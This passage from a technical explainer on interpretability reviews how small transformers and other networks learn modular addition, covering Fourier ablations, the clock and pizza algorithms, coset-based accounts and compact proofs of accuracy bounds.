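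They also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. The 51 unused frequencies serve as controls. If removing them had also damaged the network, the damage from removing a key frequency would have been weak evidence that the network relies on that frequency in particular.

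Removing the ten directions from the neuron outputs raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than uniform guessing. Step 3 had already made this likely, because W_L passes on almost nothing except those ten directions. Without them, the neurons have almost no influence on the logits, whatever they compute. The experiment still confirms that the network has no other way to get the answer. The residual stream carries some information past the neurons, but not enough to do the addition.

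### Why deleting parts can improve a network

Four of the changes in the table reduced the loss, by between 50% and about 80%, so the network worked better with parts missing. In the AXRP interview, Nanda described the memorised training answers as a source of noise on inputs outside the training set. If some of this memorisation survives in the trained network, deleting everything except the key frequencies removes it, which may explain the improvement.

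Noise raises the loss even if it favours no particular answer. When the network is almost certain, a wrong answer whose logit is g below the right one adds about e^(−g) to the loss. Suppose that noise raises this gap by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average gap stays the same, but the average loss becomes

$$\frac{e^{2} + e^{-2}}{2} \approx 3.8$$

times as large, because the inputs with a smaller gap add more than the others save. Deleting this noise would cut the loss by about 73%, close to the 70% drop that Nanda and his co-authors saw when they kept only the key-frequency components of the logits.

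The gains are also smaller than the percentages suggest. A loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ means the network gives the wrong answers a combined probability of about 1 in 4 million. If they shared it equally, the right answer's logit would be about 20 higher than each of theirs. Reducing the loss by 70% would widen this gap to about 21. The network already ranked the right answer first, so its accuracy could not improve.

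Such an improvement shows that the network did not need the deleted parts. It is weaker evidence about how the remaining parts work, since removing noise would also help a network that used another algorithm. The coefficients in step 4 are stronger evidence for the clock algorithm because they show what the remaining parts compute.

### Editing values after the network has run

In the AXRP interview, Nanda acknowledged a further weakness in some of these ablations. He and his colleagues ran all 12,769 inputs through the network, collected the activations and then deleted components from the complete set, which he called "reasonable to take issue with".

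Each Fourier component is a kind of average over the whole table of inputs, so after an edit to these components, the logits for 90 + 40 depend partly on what the network computed for 100 + 30 and every other pair. If an analyst keeps only the part of a table that depends on a + b, every entry becomes the average over all 113 pairs with the same sum. If the network added most of those pairs correctly and a few incorrectly, the averaging could correct the mistakes and make the edited network look more accurate than its mechanism is.

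The experiments with the ten directions don't have this problem. They change the 512 neuron outputs for one pair at a time, using directions that come from the weights. When Nanda and his co-authors kept only these directions, the loss fell by half, a smaller drop than in the experiments that averaged over inputs. The smaller figure is the safer one to rely on.

An analyst can also edit the input side and let the rest of the network run as usual. *Grokking Can Be Steered* does this with modulus 31, on five networks for each of two learning rules. It ranks the input frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, which requires no data, and measures test accuracy after keeping or removing the strongest ones. For comparison, it does the same with randomly chosen frequencies, in 20 draws per network. These networks also relied on a small set of input frequencies.

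### What the account leaves out of the main network

Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas and left the other 79, which missed the 85% threshold, unchanged. A stricter experiment covered all 512 neurons, keeping only the cosine and sine of the summed angle in each, and it reduced the loss to 5.54 × 10⁻⁸. This suggests that the network needs nothing else from the 79, although the experiment is one of those that average over inputs. Nanda also noticed a group of neurons that ReLU never sets to zero and that follow no particular frequency, but he was not sure what use they were to the network.

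The account is also less complete for the hidden neurons than for the attention heads. For the heads, Nanda and his co-authors traced the waves back to the weights. The embedding and a head's matrices together give each input number a fixed attention score, and these scores follow a wave. Softmax turns the difference between the scores for a and b into an attention weight almost linearly, and replacing it with a straight line lowered the loss slightly, to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

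No such derivation exists for the hidden neurons. Steps 4 and 5 establish that the neurons' outputs contain the right products, but not how ReLU and the input weights create them. This gap matters because the attention heads account for products at only two of the five frequencies.

In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) examined how closely the network's internal computation resembles true multiplication. Using Nanda's published weights, they first confirmed that the network answers all 12,769 pairs correctly, with a loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷. They then replaced each number's embedding with its component at one key frequency, which is a point on a plane with cosine and sine axes. They moved this point continuously and measured how the neurons' contribution to the logits at that frequency changed.

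Adding angles on a circle is equivalent to multiplying complex numbers. If one factor stays fixed and the other moves around a small circle, the product moves around a circle too. In the trained network, the path was usually an ellipse, whose typical length was 1.9 to 2.6 times its width, depending on the frequency. The network also reversed the direction of travel in some regions, which covered about 1% of the sampled points at frequency 14 and 21% at frequency 42.

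Most of these in-between inputs never reach the network, so the distortion is consistent with its perfect accuracy on whole numbers. In a test on weights saved earlier in training, Fuentes and colleagues also found almost no relation between the distortion and the margin of the right answer at a given input. Their measurements suggest that the network approximates multiplication well enough for the 113 numbers it has to add, without containing a general mechanism for multiplying waves. The clock algorithm correctly describes what the network computes from its actual inputs, but only loosely how the layers compute it.

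### Repeating the analysis on other networks

Nanda had formed the hypothesis on the main network, so other networks provided a fairer test. Lawrence Chan, his co-author, repeated the analysis on four that differed only in their random starting point. Each had a different set of three or four key frequencies. The test in step 4 gave similar results to before, with 92.7% to 99.3% of variance explained. Removing the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it to about a quarter of its original value.

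Nanda and colleagues also summarise 27 networks with other training sets, moduli, numbers of layers or methods of regularisation (techniques, such as weight decay, that discourage overfitting). They conclude that every network that generalised with weight decay uses some variation of the algorithm. In 20 of these 21 networks, the sum of cosines explained at least 84% of the variance in the logits. The exception was a network trained on 80% of the pairs. They found just two key frequencies in it, 38 and 41, and the sum of cosines explained only 63.9% of the variance in its logits, although its test accuracy was above 99.95%.

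Six of the 27 networks were trained with dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout switches off neurons at random during training. The embeddings of these six networks were not sparse, so step 1 alone would have been discouraging. In the three with the lower dropout rate, the formula explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and his co-authors suggest that these networks had not trained for long enough, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation.

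These networks were examined in much less detail than the main one, mostly through summary figures. When the formula fails to explain more than a third of the variance in a network's logits, the network may be using a very noisy version of the clock algorithm, or it may be adding in a different way.

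## Checking whether other networks use the same algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found cosines of the summed angle in almost every network they trained with weight decay, but all of those networks could use attention to multiply. Zhong and colleagues trained similar one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and, in some of them, fixed the attention weights so that both numbers always counted equally. The networks with fixed attention also learned circular embeddings and added perfectly, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used a different method, the pizza algorithm.

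### The pizza algorithm

As in the clock algorithm, the embedding places a and b on a circle at the angles w_k a and w_k b. The network then averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\cdot\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The bracketed term is a direction that depends only on the sum of a and b. The factor in front determines how far the midpoint is from the centre, and a negative factor puts it on the opposite side. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The name comes from cutting the disc into 2p slices, with two opposite slices for each answer.

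To find the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. This also makes the side of the centre irrelevant, because opposite directions differ by 180° and doubling turns this into a full turn. Absolute values can do the doubling approximately:

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t.$$

The two sides agree at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. ReLU neurons can compute the absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, the network can compute

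$$\alpha = |x| - |y|, \qquad \beta = \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt 2},$$

which are roughly the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b), both multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The last step is again the same as in the clock algorithm. Each candidate's score is α cos(w_k c) + β sin(w_k c), which gives

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The earlier example of 5 + 4 modulo 7 shows the difference. At frequency 1, the midpoint of the two points is (−0.562, −0.704), at an angle of 231.4°. Doubling this angle gives 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The absolute values give α = −0.143 and β = 0.794, a point at about 100°. Candidate 2 scores highest, at 0.81, followed by candidate 1 at 0.53.

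Trained networks use more terms than this. Zhong and colleagues traced the calculation through the weights of a network with two hidden layers and no attention. In its first hidden layer, 44 neurons handled a single circle. For a midpoint at angle t and distance 1 from the centre, the combined output of these neurons was close to 8 cos(2t + 2), a cosine of twice the angle plus a shift.

### Inputs on opposite sides of the circle

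The algorithm works badly when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is exactly at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but with p = 59 the factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| can still fall to cos(29π/59), about 0.027. The correct answer's margin over the other answers at that frequency is then less than 3% of its value when a = b.

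Using several circles helps because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely had three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are nearly opposite at frequency 17, where the factor is 0.027. The factors at the other two frequencies are 0.53 and 0.34, so the right answer still gets a total score of about 0.90 if the circles have equal weight.

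Zhong and his co-authors tested this by keeping only some of the embedding's principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. With two components, which form one circle, accuracy was 32.8%. With the first six, which the paper describes as three circles, it was 91.4%. Elsewhere the paper reports 99.7% accuracy for the three main circles but does not explain the difference.

For each main circle, the embedding also contained a weaker companion circle with twice the frequency. Numbers nearly opposite each other on the main circle are close together on the companion, so the companion works best where the main circle fails. By the end of training, the companions contributed little and gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network needs them early in training and that weight decay later shrinks them.

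### Tests that separate clock from pizza

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to distinguish the two algorithms, since the embedding cannot be used to tell them apart. They used these measures to compare the constant-attention network with one that had ordinary attention.

| Test | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
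| Accuracy with the first six principal components | 100% | 91.4% |
| Errors when only one circle remains | do not depend on a − b | concentrated at certain values of a − b |

Gradient symmetry measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. For a given a, b and c, the analyst calculates the gradient of candidate c's logit with respect to the embedding of a and with respect to the embedding of b. The measure is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the gradients are identical and their similarity is 1. In the clock formula, the gradients are unit vectors at the angles w_k(c − b) and w_k(c − a), so their similarity is cos(w_k(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs.

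By this standard, the ordinary-attention network is not a pure clock, since it scores 33% instead of zero. The constant-attention network's 99.37% is also weaker evidence of what it learned than it seems. Constant attention passes the two embeddings to the hidden neurons mostly as a sum, which makes a high score likely whatever the network learns.

Distance irrelevance uses only the correct answer's logit. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts. Under an exact clock formula, the correct answer's logit would be the same for every pair, so the ratio would be zero divided by zero. The score of 0.85 therefore describes variation that the clock formula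 doesn't explain, which in this network follows a + b rather than a − b.

Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the logits of the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. The 75% fit is little support for the clock algorithm, because the two formulas differ only by the factor that depends on a − b, and their correlation is about 0.90. Even if a network followed the pizza formula perfectly, the clock formula would still explain about 80% of the variance in its logits.

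The same calculation can be applied to the networks that Nanda and colleagues summarised. They fitted the coefficients of the clock formula to each network, and a formula fitted this way can explain at most 0.90², or 81%, of the variance in a pure pizza network. It explained 95% in their main network, which therefore cannot be a pure pizza network. The figures for three networks trained with dropout (71% to 74%) and for the network trained on 80% of the pairs (63.9%) are below the limit, so these networks could use the pizza algorithm or a mixture of the two algorithms. The tests above could help to tell which.

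### How attention and width affect the choice

To see what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers between the two extremes. They replaced each attention matrix M with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J,$$

where J is a matrix of ones and α, the attention rate, runs from 0 for constant attention to 1 for ordinary attention. They drew α at random for one-layer networks of width 128, then varied the width between 32 and 512 as well.

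By these measures, networks with low attention rates appeared to use the pizza algorithm and those with high rates the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp change between them. In wider networks the change came at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does less for attention, because an attention weight remains a single number however long the vectors are. They found similar results when they used a smoother activation function, added an equals sign to the input, or gave the two numbers separate embeddings.

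A transformer with full attention can learn the clock algorithm, but it does not always do so. After several attempts at width 1,024, Zhong and colleagues obtained one with a gradient symmetry of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, well within the range for the pizza algorithm. They also suggest that some networks may use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

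Whether a network is labeled a pizza or a clock depends partly on the threshold chosen for distance irrelevance. The paper describes 0.4 as the usual divide, but uses 0.6 in the sweep.

### What "non-circular" means

In the main plots of their sweep, Zhong and colleagues included only networks with circular embeddings, which left out most of the networks they trained. Among the transformers that reached perfect test accuracy, 34.31% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, compared with 9.95% for two layers, 11.55% for three and 6.08% for four. Principal component plots of some of the other networks showed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which the researchers describe as signs of further algorithms and leave for later work.

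They define circularity using the first four principal components of the embedding. For each component, they find the frequency that accounts for the largest share of its squared size, then average the four shares. A network counts as circular if the average is at least 99.5%. This threshold is strict enough that a network fails if three components are perfect waves and the fourth has 97% of its squared size at one frequency, because the average is then 99.25%.

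McCracken and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the strange curves. They examined a network that added modulo 91 and plotted its principal components in different pairs. The first two components both had frequency 35 and formed a circle. The first and third, with frequencies 35 and 8, traced a Lissajous curve, the looping figure produced when the horizontal and vertical coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. In this network, the strange curves came from plotting a component of one circle against a component of another.

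This explains the pictures better than the percentages, because the circularity score treats each component separately and does not depend on how they are paired. But a component can also mix frequencies. If two circles are about equally strong, principal component analysis may return blends of them, which lowers the score even though both circles are present. A network scored as non-circular may therefore still use the ordinary clock or pizza algorithm. It remains unclear what most of the excluded networks do, because McCracken and colleagues show the components of only one network, though they claim to have resolved all the open questions about these embeddings.

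### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues go further and argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together identify any number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be on the list 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and also on the list 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number from 0 to 90 on both lists is 10. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder.

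A wave can pick out a coset. In the earlier example of frequency 11 modulo 66, all the multiples of 6 share one point on the circle, so a neuron that follows this cosine has the same value at each of them. Modulo 67, each number has its own point, but six steps still cover 66 of the 67 places around the circle, so the neuron's value is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12. It responds almost equally to 55, 61, 0, 6 and 12, and McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In general, it is the set

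$$\{c - k_1 d,\ \dots,\ c-d,\ c,\ c+d,\ \dots,\ c+k_2 d\},$$

where d is the step that moves a number one place around the circle at the neuron's frequency.

The abstract algorithm, which covers both the clock and pizza algorithms, uses a few random frequencies. At each frequency, neurons respond to approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the network sums their effects on the logits. A wrong answer may be close to the right one on the circle for one frequency, but it is unlikely to be close on all the circles.

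To support this claim, McCracken and colleagues trained both kinds of transformer and networks without attention, each with one to four layers. They found that a sum of two waves with the same frequency, one in a and one in b, closely matched the input to most first-layer neurons. Across a wide range of learning rates and weight decays, replacing the neurons with fitted formulas left accuracy at 100%. In the later layers of transformers, the formulas also needed waves in a + b.

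The fits are good evidence that these networks are built from waves of single frequencies. The claim about cosets adds little, because the definition of an approximate coset is broad enough to cover any neuron that follows such a wave. For example, the neuron modulo 67 is positive at 33 of the 67 numbers, and all 33 count as one approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is simple because they chose the definition to match what neurons do.

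The paper's evidence about preferred frequencies is also hard to interpret. With modulus 66, the networks favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, which the paper counts as strong support for the theory. With modulus 91, networks without attention showed no such preference over 100,000 random starts, which the paper also counts as support because it matches the result for the prime modulus 89. Neither result can be a strong test of the theory if both outcomes count in its favour.

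### How many frequencies a network needs

The theory also leads to a testable estimate of how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose a network draws m frequencies at random and scores candidates with an equally weighted sum of cosines, so that the right answer scores m. According to McCracken and colleagues, the right answer beats every rival by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

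where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a success probability of ρ = 0.9 and a margin parameter of δ = 0.1,

$$m > \frac{9.455 + 3.219}{2.447} \approx 5.18,$$

so six frequencies are enough, and they guarantee a margin of more than 0.6 with 90% probability.

The required number of frequencies grows only logarithmically with the modulus. At the same settings, doubling the modulus adds about 0.57 to the bound, and a modulus of 4,999 needs nine frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with moduli from single digits to several thousand, and a logarithmic curve closely fitted the number of frequencies the networks learned.

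The paper calls the bound a theorem, but its derivation relies on approximations, and the appendix describes the result as a heuristic. One approximation replaces the cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak. Another simplifies a factorial-like function at the end and makes the bound higher than necessary. Without that simplification, the derivation gives five frequencies for n = 113, the number in Nanda's main network. Nanda's other networks used three or four. This is consistent with the bound, which is the number of frequencies that is enough when they are chosen at random and does not rule out fewer.

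A network with one hidden layer that takes one-hot inputs directly, without a learned embedding, uses all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies, far more than it needs. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and they say they do not know why.

### A second look at the clock networks

Later in 2025, some of the same researchers challenged the distinction between clocks and pizzas directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined the values that enter the hidden neurons, before ReLU. They start from the formula for a neuron with a single frequency,

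$$\cos(w_k a + \phi_L) + \cos(w_k b + \phi_R),$$

where the two phases φ_L and φ_R shift the waves. If the phases are equal, the identity for a sum of cosines turns this into

$$2\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right),$$

which depends on a and b only through the pizza algorithm's midpoint. When all the neurons of one frequency have equal phases, their inputs together form a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which preserves the positions of a and b separately. Neither case produces the clock algorithm's circle, on which every pair with the same sum is at the same point.

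Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two original networks published by Zhong and colleagues. For the frequency they examined, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs in both networks, and the points formed a disc. They also trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly. With either kind of attention, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, which means that their phases were nearly equal. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur in practice.

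This is good evidence against one part of the clock account, Zhong and colleagues' claim that attention multiplies the coordinates before the hidden neurons receive them. In the published clock network, the neurons' inputs at that frequency are nearly the same as in a pizza network. There was already a similar hint in Nanda's main network, where the attention heads supplied products at only two of the five key frequencies.

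The results do not conflict with Nanda's measurements of the neurons' outputs and the logits, because both are computed after ReLU, which can create products absent from its inputs. The two-phase formula assumes there are no products, so the theorem cannot rule out that attention creates them. The paper's appendix reports that a few neurons in transformers with ordinary attention contain an additional wave in the summed angle, and it describes attention as a weak nonlinearity.

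The statistical comparison is less one-sided than the conclusion suggests. The paper compares groups of networks using a distance between distributions, where 0 means the distributions are identical. The distance between the two attention types was 0.034 for the locations of maximum activation, 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetry. The paper's table labels the last of these a very strong difference, but the text describes the two types as very close under all metrics.

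They also trained their networks differently from Zhong's, using 90% of the pairs instead of 80%, small batches and a different weight penalty. The proportions they found may therefore not apply to Zhong's networks.

The clearest contrast was between two types of network without attention, one that adds the embeddings of a and b and one that concatenates them. They were at opposite extremes on both of Zhong's measures, and the attention networks were spread out between them, with considerable overlap. Zhong and colleagues had also found very high distance irrelevance in networks that concatenate. The measures thus seem to place networks on a continuous scale, from equal phases to independent ones, instead of sorting them into two kinds.

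### Whether these are the same algorithm

Whether networks use the same algorithm depends on how generally we describe it. Most of the networks examined closely use waves of a few frequencies, score each candidate answer with a cosine and add the scores. Clocks and pizzas both fit this description, and we can use it to make useful predictions, for example that removing all the key frequencies will destroy a network's accuracy. McCracken and colleagues find only one algorithm because they define a network's algorithm as its overall strategy.

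At a more detailed level, the networks differ in how strongly the right answer's logit depends on the difference between a and b. With only one circle left, the pizza network fails when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle, while the clock network's errors do not depend on the difference. The abstract algorithm leaves out this detail, so it is not enough to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

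McCracken and colleagues refer to a similar distinction in cognitive science, Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguishes the problem a system solves, the method it uses, and the physical workings that carry out the method. Their work and Zhong's are compatible if one reads them as answers at different levels. The stronger claims on each side are harder to defend. Zhong's two algorithms are less separate than their names imply, and two networks that fit the same abstract algorithm may still calculate differently, since any set of single-frequency neurons fits it.

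### Recurrent, low-precision and many-input networks

Researchers have found the same waves in networks that differ much more from Nanda's transformer. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network that reads its inputs one at a time and updates an internal state of 256 numbers. It learned to add modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. The same six frequencies dominated its embedding, internal states and output weights, and repeated runs produced between six and eight frequencies.

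Rangamani then removed frequencies from the output weights. Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Accuracy fell to 87.3% with three removed, 28.3% with four and 0.885%, the level of chance, with all six. At each frequency, the final state closely matched a wave in a + b, with relative errors between 0.3% and 1.7%. The pizza algorithm's extra factor would leave about 19% of the variance unexplained, so these small errors suggest that factor is largely absent. The recurrent network therefore closely resembles the clock algorithm at its output, although the study does not show how the network's layers multiply the coordinates.

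The evidence from low-precision networks is weaker. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, restricted most weights to −1 and 1, or −1, 0 and 1, while leaving the embedding and unembedding matrices at full precision. Li hoped these weights would lead to a simpler, discrete method of addition, but a few key frequencies appeared again, with more noise than at full precision, and single-frequency formulas explained less of the neurons' variance. Li says there is no conclusive evidence of which algorithm these networks learned, and the study did not apply the tests that distinguish clocks from pizzas.

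Adding more than two numbers should make the difference between the algorithms larger. The clock algorithm can rotate once more for each extra number. The pizza algorithm relies on the midpoint of two points lying at half their summed angle or directly opposite, and this doesn't generalize to three points. For example, the average of points at 0°, 0° and 90° lies at an angle of 26.6°, whereas a third of the summed angle is 30°. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues cite a study by Chenyang Li and others of modular addition with multiple inputs as further evidence that each neuron has a single frequency, but such neurons would be consistent with several ways of combining the inputs.

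## Measuring how complete an explanation is

The pizza algorithm depends on hidden neurons that double an angle. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by running every input through the neurons, which left the same gap as in Nanda's main network. Anyone can record what a small network does with every input without understanding the network, so such a record doesn't explain how the neurons produce their output. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the neurons in pizza networks do this, and judged how complete their explanation was by how much of the neurons' behaviour they could guarantee without running the inputs.

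### Neurons as rectangles

Yip and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, with attention fixed so that a and b always count equally, and studied one of them in detail. It has 512 hidden neurons and four key frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. Apart from a scaling factor, a neuron of frequency k receives

$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right),$$

where the phase φ differs from neuron to neuron. The neuron's effect on the logit of candidate c follows a wave of the same frequency, cos(w_k c + ψ). When they compared the two phases, they found that ψ was almost exactly twice φ.

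This doubling explains how the neurons get from half the summed angle to the whole of it. Suppose there were infinitely many neurons of frequency k, with phases spread evenly around the circle. Adding up their effects on candidate c would then mean taking an integral, the area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi=\frac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

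The right-hand side is the familiar score for candidate c. Substituting θ = φ + w_k(a + b)/2 turns the second cosine into cos(2θ − w_k(a + b − c)), which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part cancels because it has opposite signs on the two sides of θ = 0. ReLU removes everything outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, and the area under cos θ cos 2θ in that range is 2/3.

The formula leaves out the factor cos(w_k(a − b)/2), which multiplies every neuron's input equally. If this factor is negative, the neurons on the opposite side of the circle become active instead, but the difference again disappears when the phase is doubled, so the integral stays the same.

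A real network has a finite number of neurons, and each contributes a rectangle to an approximation of this area. The rectangle's height is the neuron's activation times its output weight, and its width depends on the overall size of the neuron's weights. The earlier example of 5 + 4 modulo 7 works with just eight neurons, whose phases are 45° apart. At frequency 1, half the summed angle is 231.4°. ReLU sets four of the neurons to zero, and the other four contribute to the score of candidate 2 as follows.

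| Phase φ | Activation | Output weight for candidate 2 | Height of rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.112 | −0.975 | −0.109 |
| 90° | 0.782 | 0.223 | 0.174 |
| 135° | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.969 |
| 180° | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.139 |

The heights add up to 0.895. Each rectangle is 45° wide, or 0.785 radians, so the total area is 0.703, about 5% more than the exact value of 0.667. The same calculation gives 0.464 for candidate 1 and 0.413 for candidate 3, so the correct answer has the largest area.

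### How tight the error bounds are

Yip and colleagues tried every input and found that the trained network's rectangles miss the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They then used the weights alone to calculate an upper limit on this error. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so its height at any point differs from its height at the neuron's phase by at most twice the distance between the point and the phase. Adding up these worst cases, and allowing for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases, gives a limit that holds for all inputs. The time this takes grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, instead of with their product.

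The error is guaranteed to be at most 70% of the size of the integral at frequency 12, and the limits at the other three frequencies are between 48% and 54%. An estimate of zero for every output would have an error of 100%, so the integral does explain something about the neurons. But the limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. The errors partly cancel where some rectangles are too wide and their neighbours too narrow, and Yip and his co-authors could not find a way to account for this with little computation.

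One reason for the loose limits is that the phases are not regularly spaced, although they cover the whole circle as the explanation requires. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The paper calls this roughly uniform, but if the phases were scattered at random, the standard deviation of the gaps would also be about as large as their average.

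The bound also covers only part of the calculation. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the published bounds apply to the |x|/2 term. They leave out the x/2 term, the biases and the information that bypasses the neurons, so they do not guarantee that the network adds correctly.

The evidence from the other networks is reasonably good. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. In 78 of those 100, the input phases closely predicted the output phases at every key frequency. The paper concludes that most trained networks work this way, although 78 of 151 is a narrow majority.

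### Why a pizza network can look like a clock

The explanation also had to account for why the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the main network's logits and the pizza formula only 86%, even though the network had fixed attention and was supposed to use the pizza algorithm. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value half of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%.

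They traced the difference to a weaker second wave in each neuron's input, usually at twice the main frequency. These are the companion circles that Zhong and colleagues had noticed in the embedding. The second wave passes through the x/2 half of ReLU and adds a term to the logits that is proportional to

$$-\cos(w_k(a-b))\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

When a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, the pizza algorithm is weakest and cos(w_k(a − b)) is close to −1, so the extra term raises the right answer's score by nearly its maximum. When a equals b, the pizza factor is largest and the extra term lowers the score. Together, the two terms make the margin depend less on a − b, as in the clock algorithm. Yip's networks used a weight decay of only 0.01, which may have been too little to shrink the companion circles in the way Zhong and colleagues had suggested.

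The clock formula's 95% fit in Nanda's main network is too close for a pure pizza network, but a pizza network with companion circles can exceed it. Such a fit therefore does not show that the multiplication happened in attention, which weakens one argument for the clock algorithm.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of measuring an explanation by what it can guarantee in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to write a program that takes a network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. The bound must be valid for every network, including those the explanation does not fit, so a wrong explanation can make the bound too low to be useful but cannot make it false.

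A program can compute a lower bound on a network's accuracy without any explanation of how the network works. It can run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation, or it can always return 0%, which is a valid bound and takes almost no computation. A good explanation should make it possible to get a high bound with much less computation than running every input. A complete record of the program's steps amounts to a mathematical proof of the bound, and fewer steps make a shorter proof, hence the name "compact proofs".

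Gross and colleagues tested the idea on a simpler task than modular addition. Their transformers take four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each has one attention head and no hidden neurons, and the 151 trained networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The table gives the average bound for several of their 102 proof strategies.

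| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Treat the network's paths separately and check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also group together all numbers well below the maximum | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Also reduce the attention scores to one main pattern, with a cheap limit on the error | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

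The first step down the table reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The second step reduces the computation by a further factor of about 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. Proofs further down the table rely on more of the explanation, which is only approximately true of the network.

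The method is stricter than zero or mean ablation. A proof must assume worst-case values for the unexplained parts because it includes no information that rules those values out.

Small errors can add up to a large one under this assumption. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each change the gap between two logits by 0.1, up or down at random. The total change is typically about 1, because most of the changes cancel. In the worst case, they all go in the same direction and the total is 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost always be right, but a proof that assumes the worst case can't guarantee that it is right on any input.

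Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which the network computes by multiplying several matrices. A single pattern approximates the product very well. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, even a very good account of a deep network might not lead to a useful proof.

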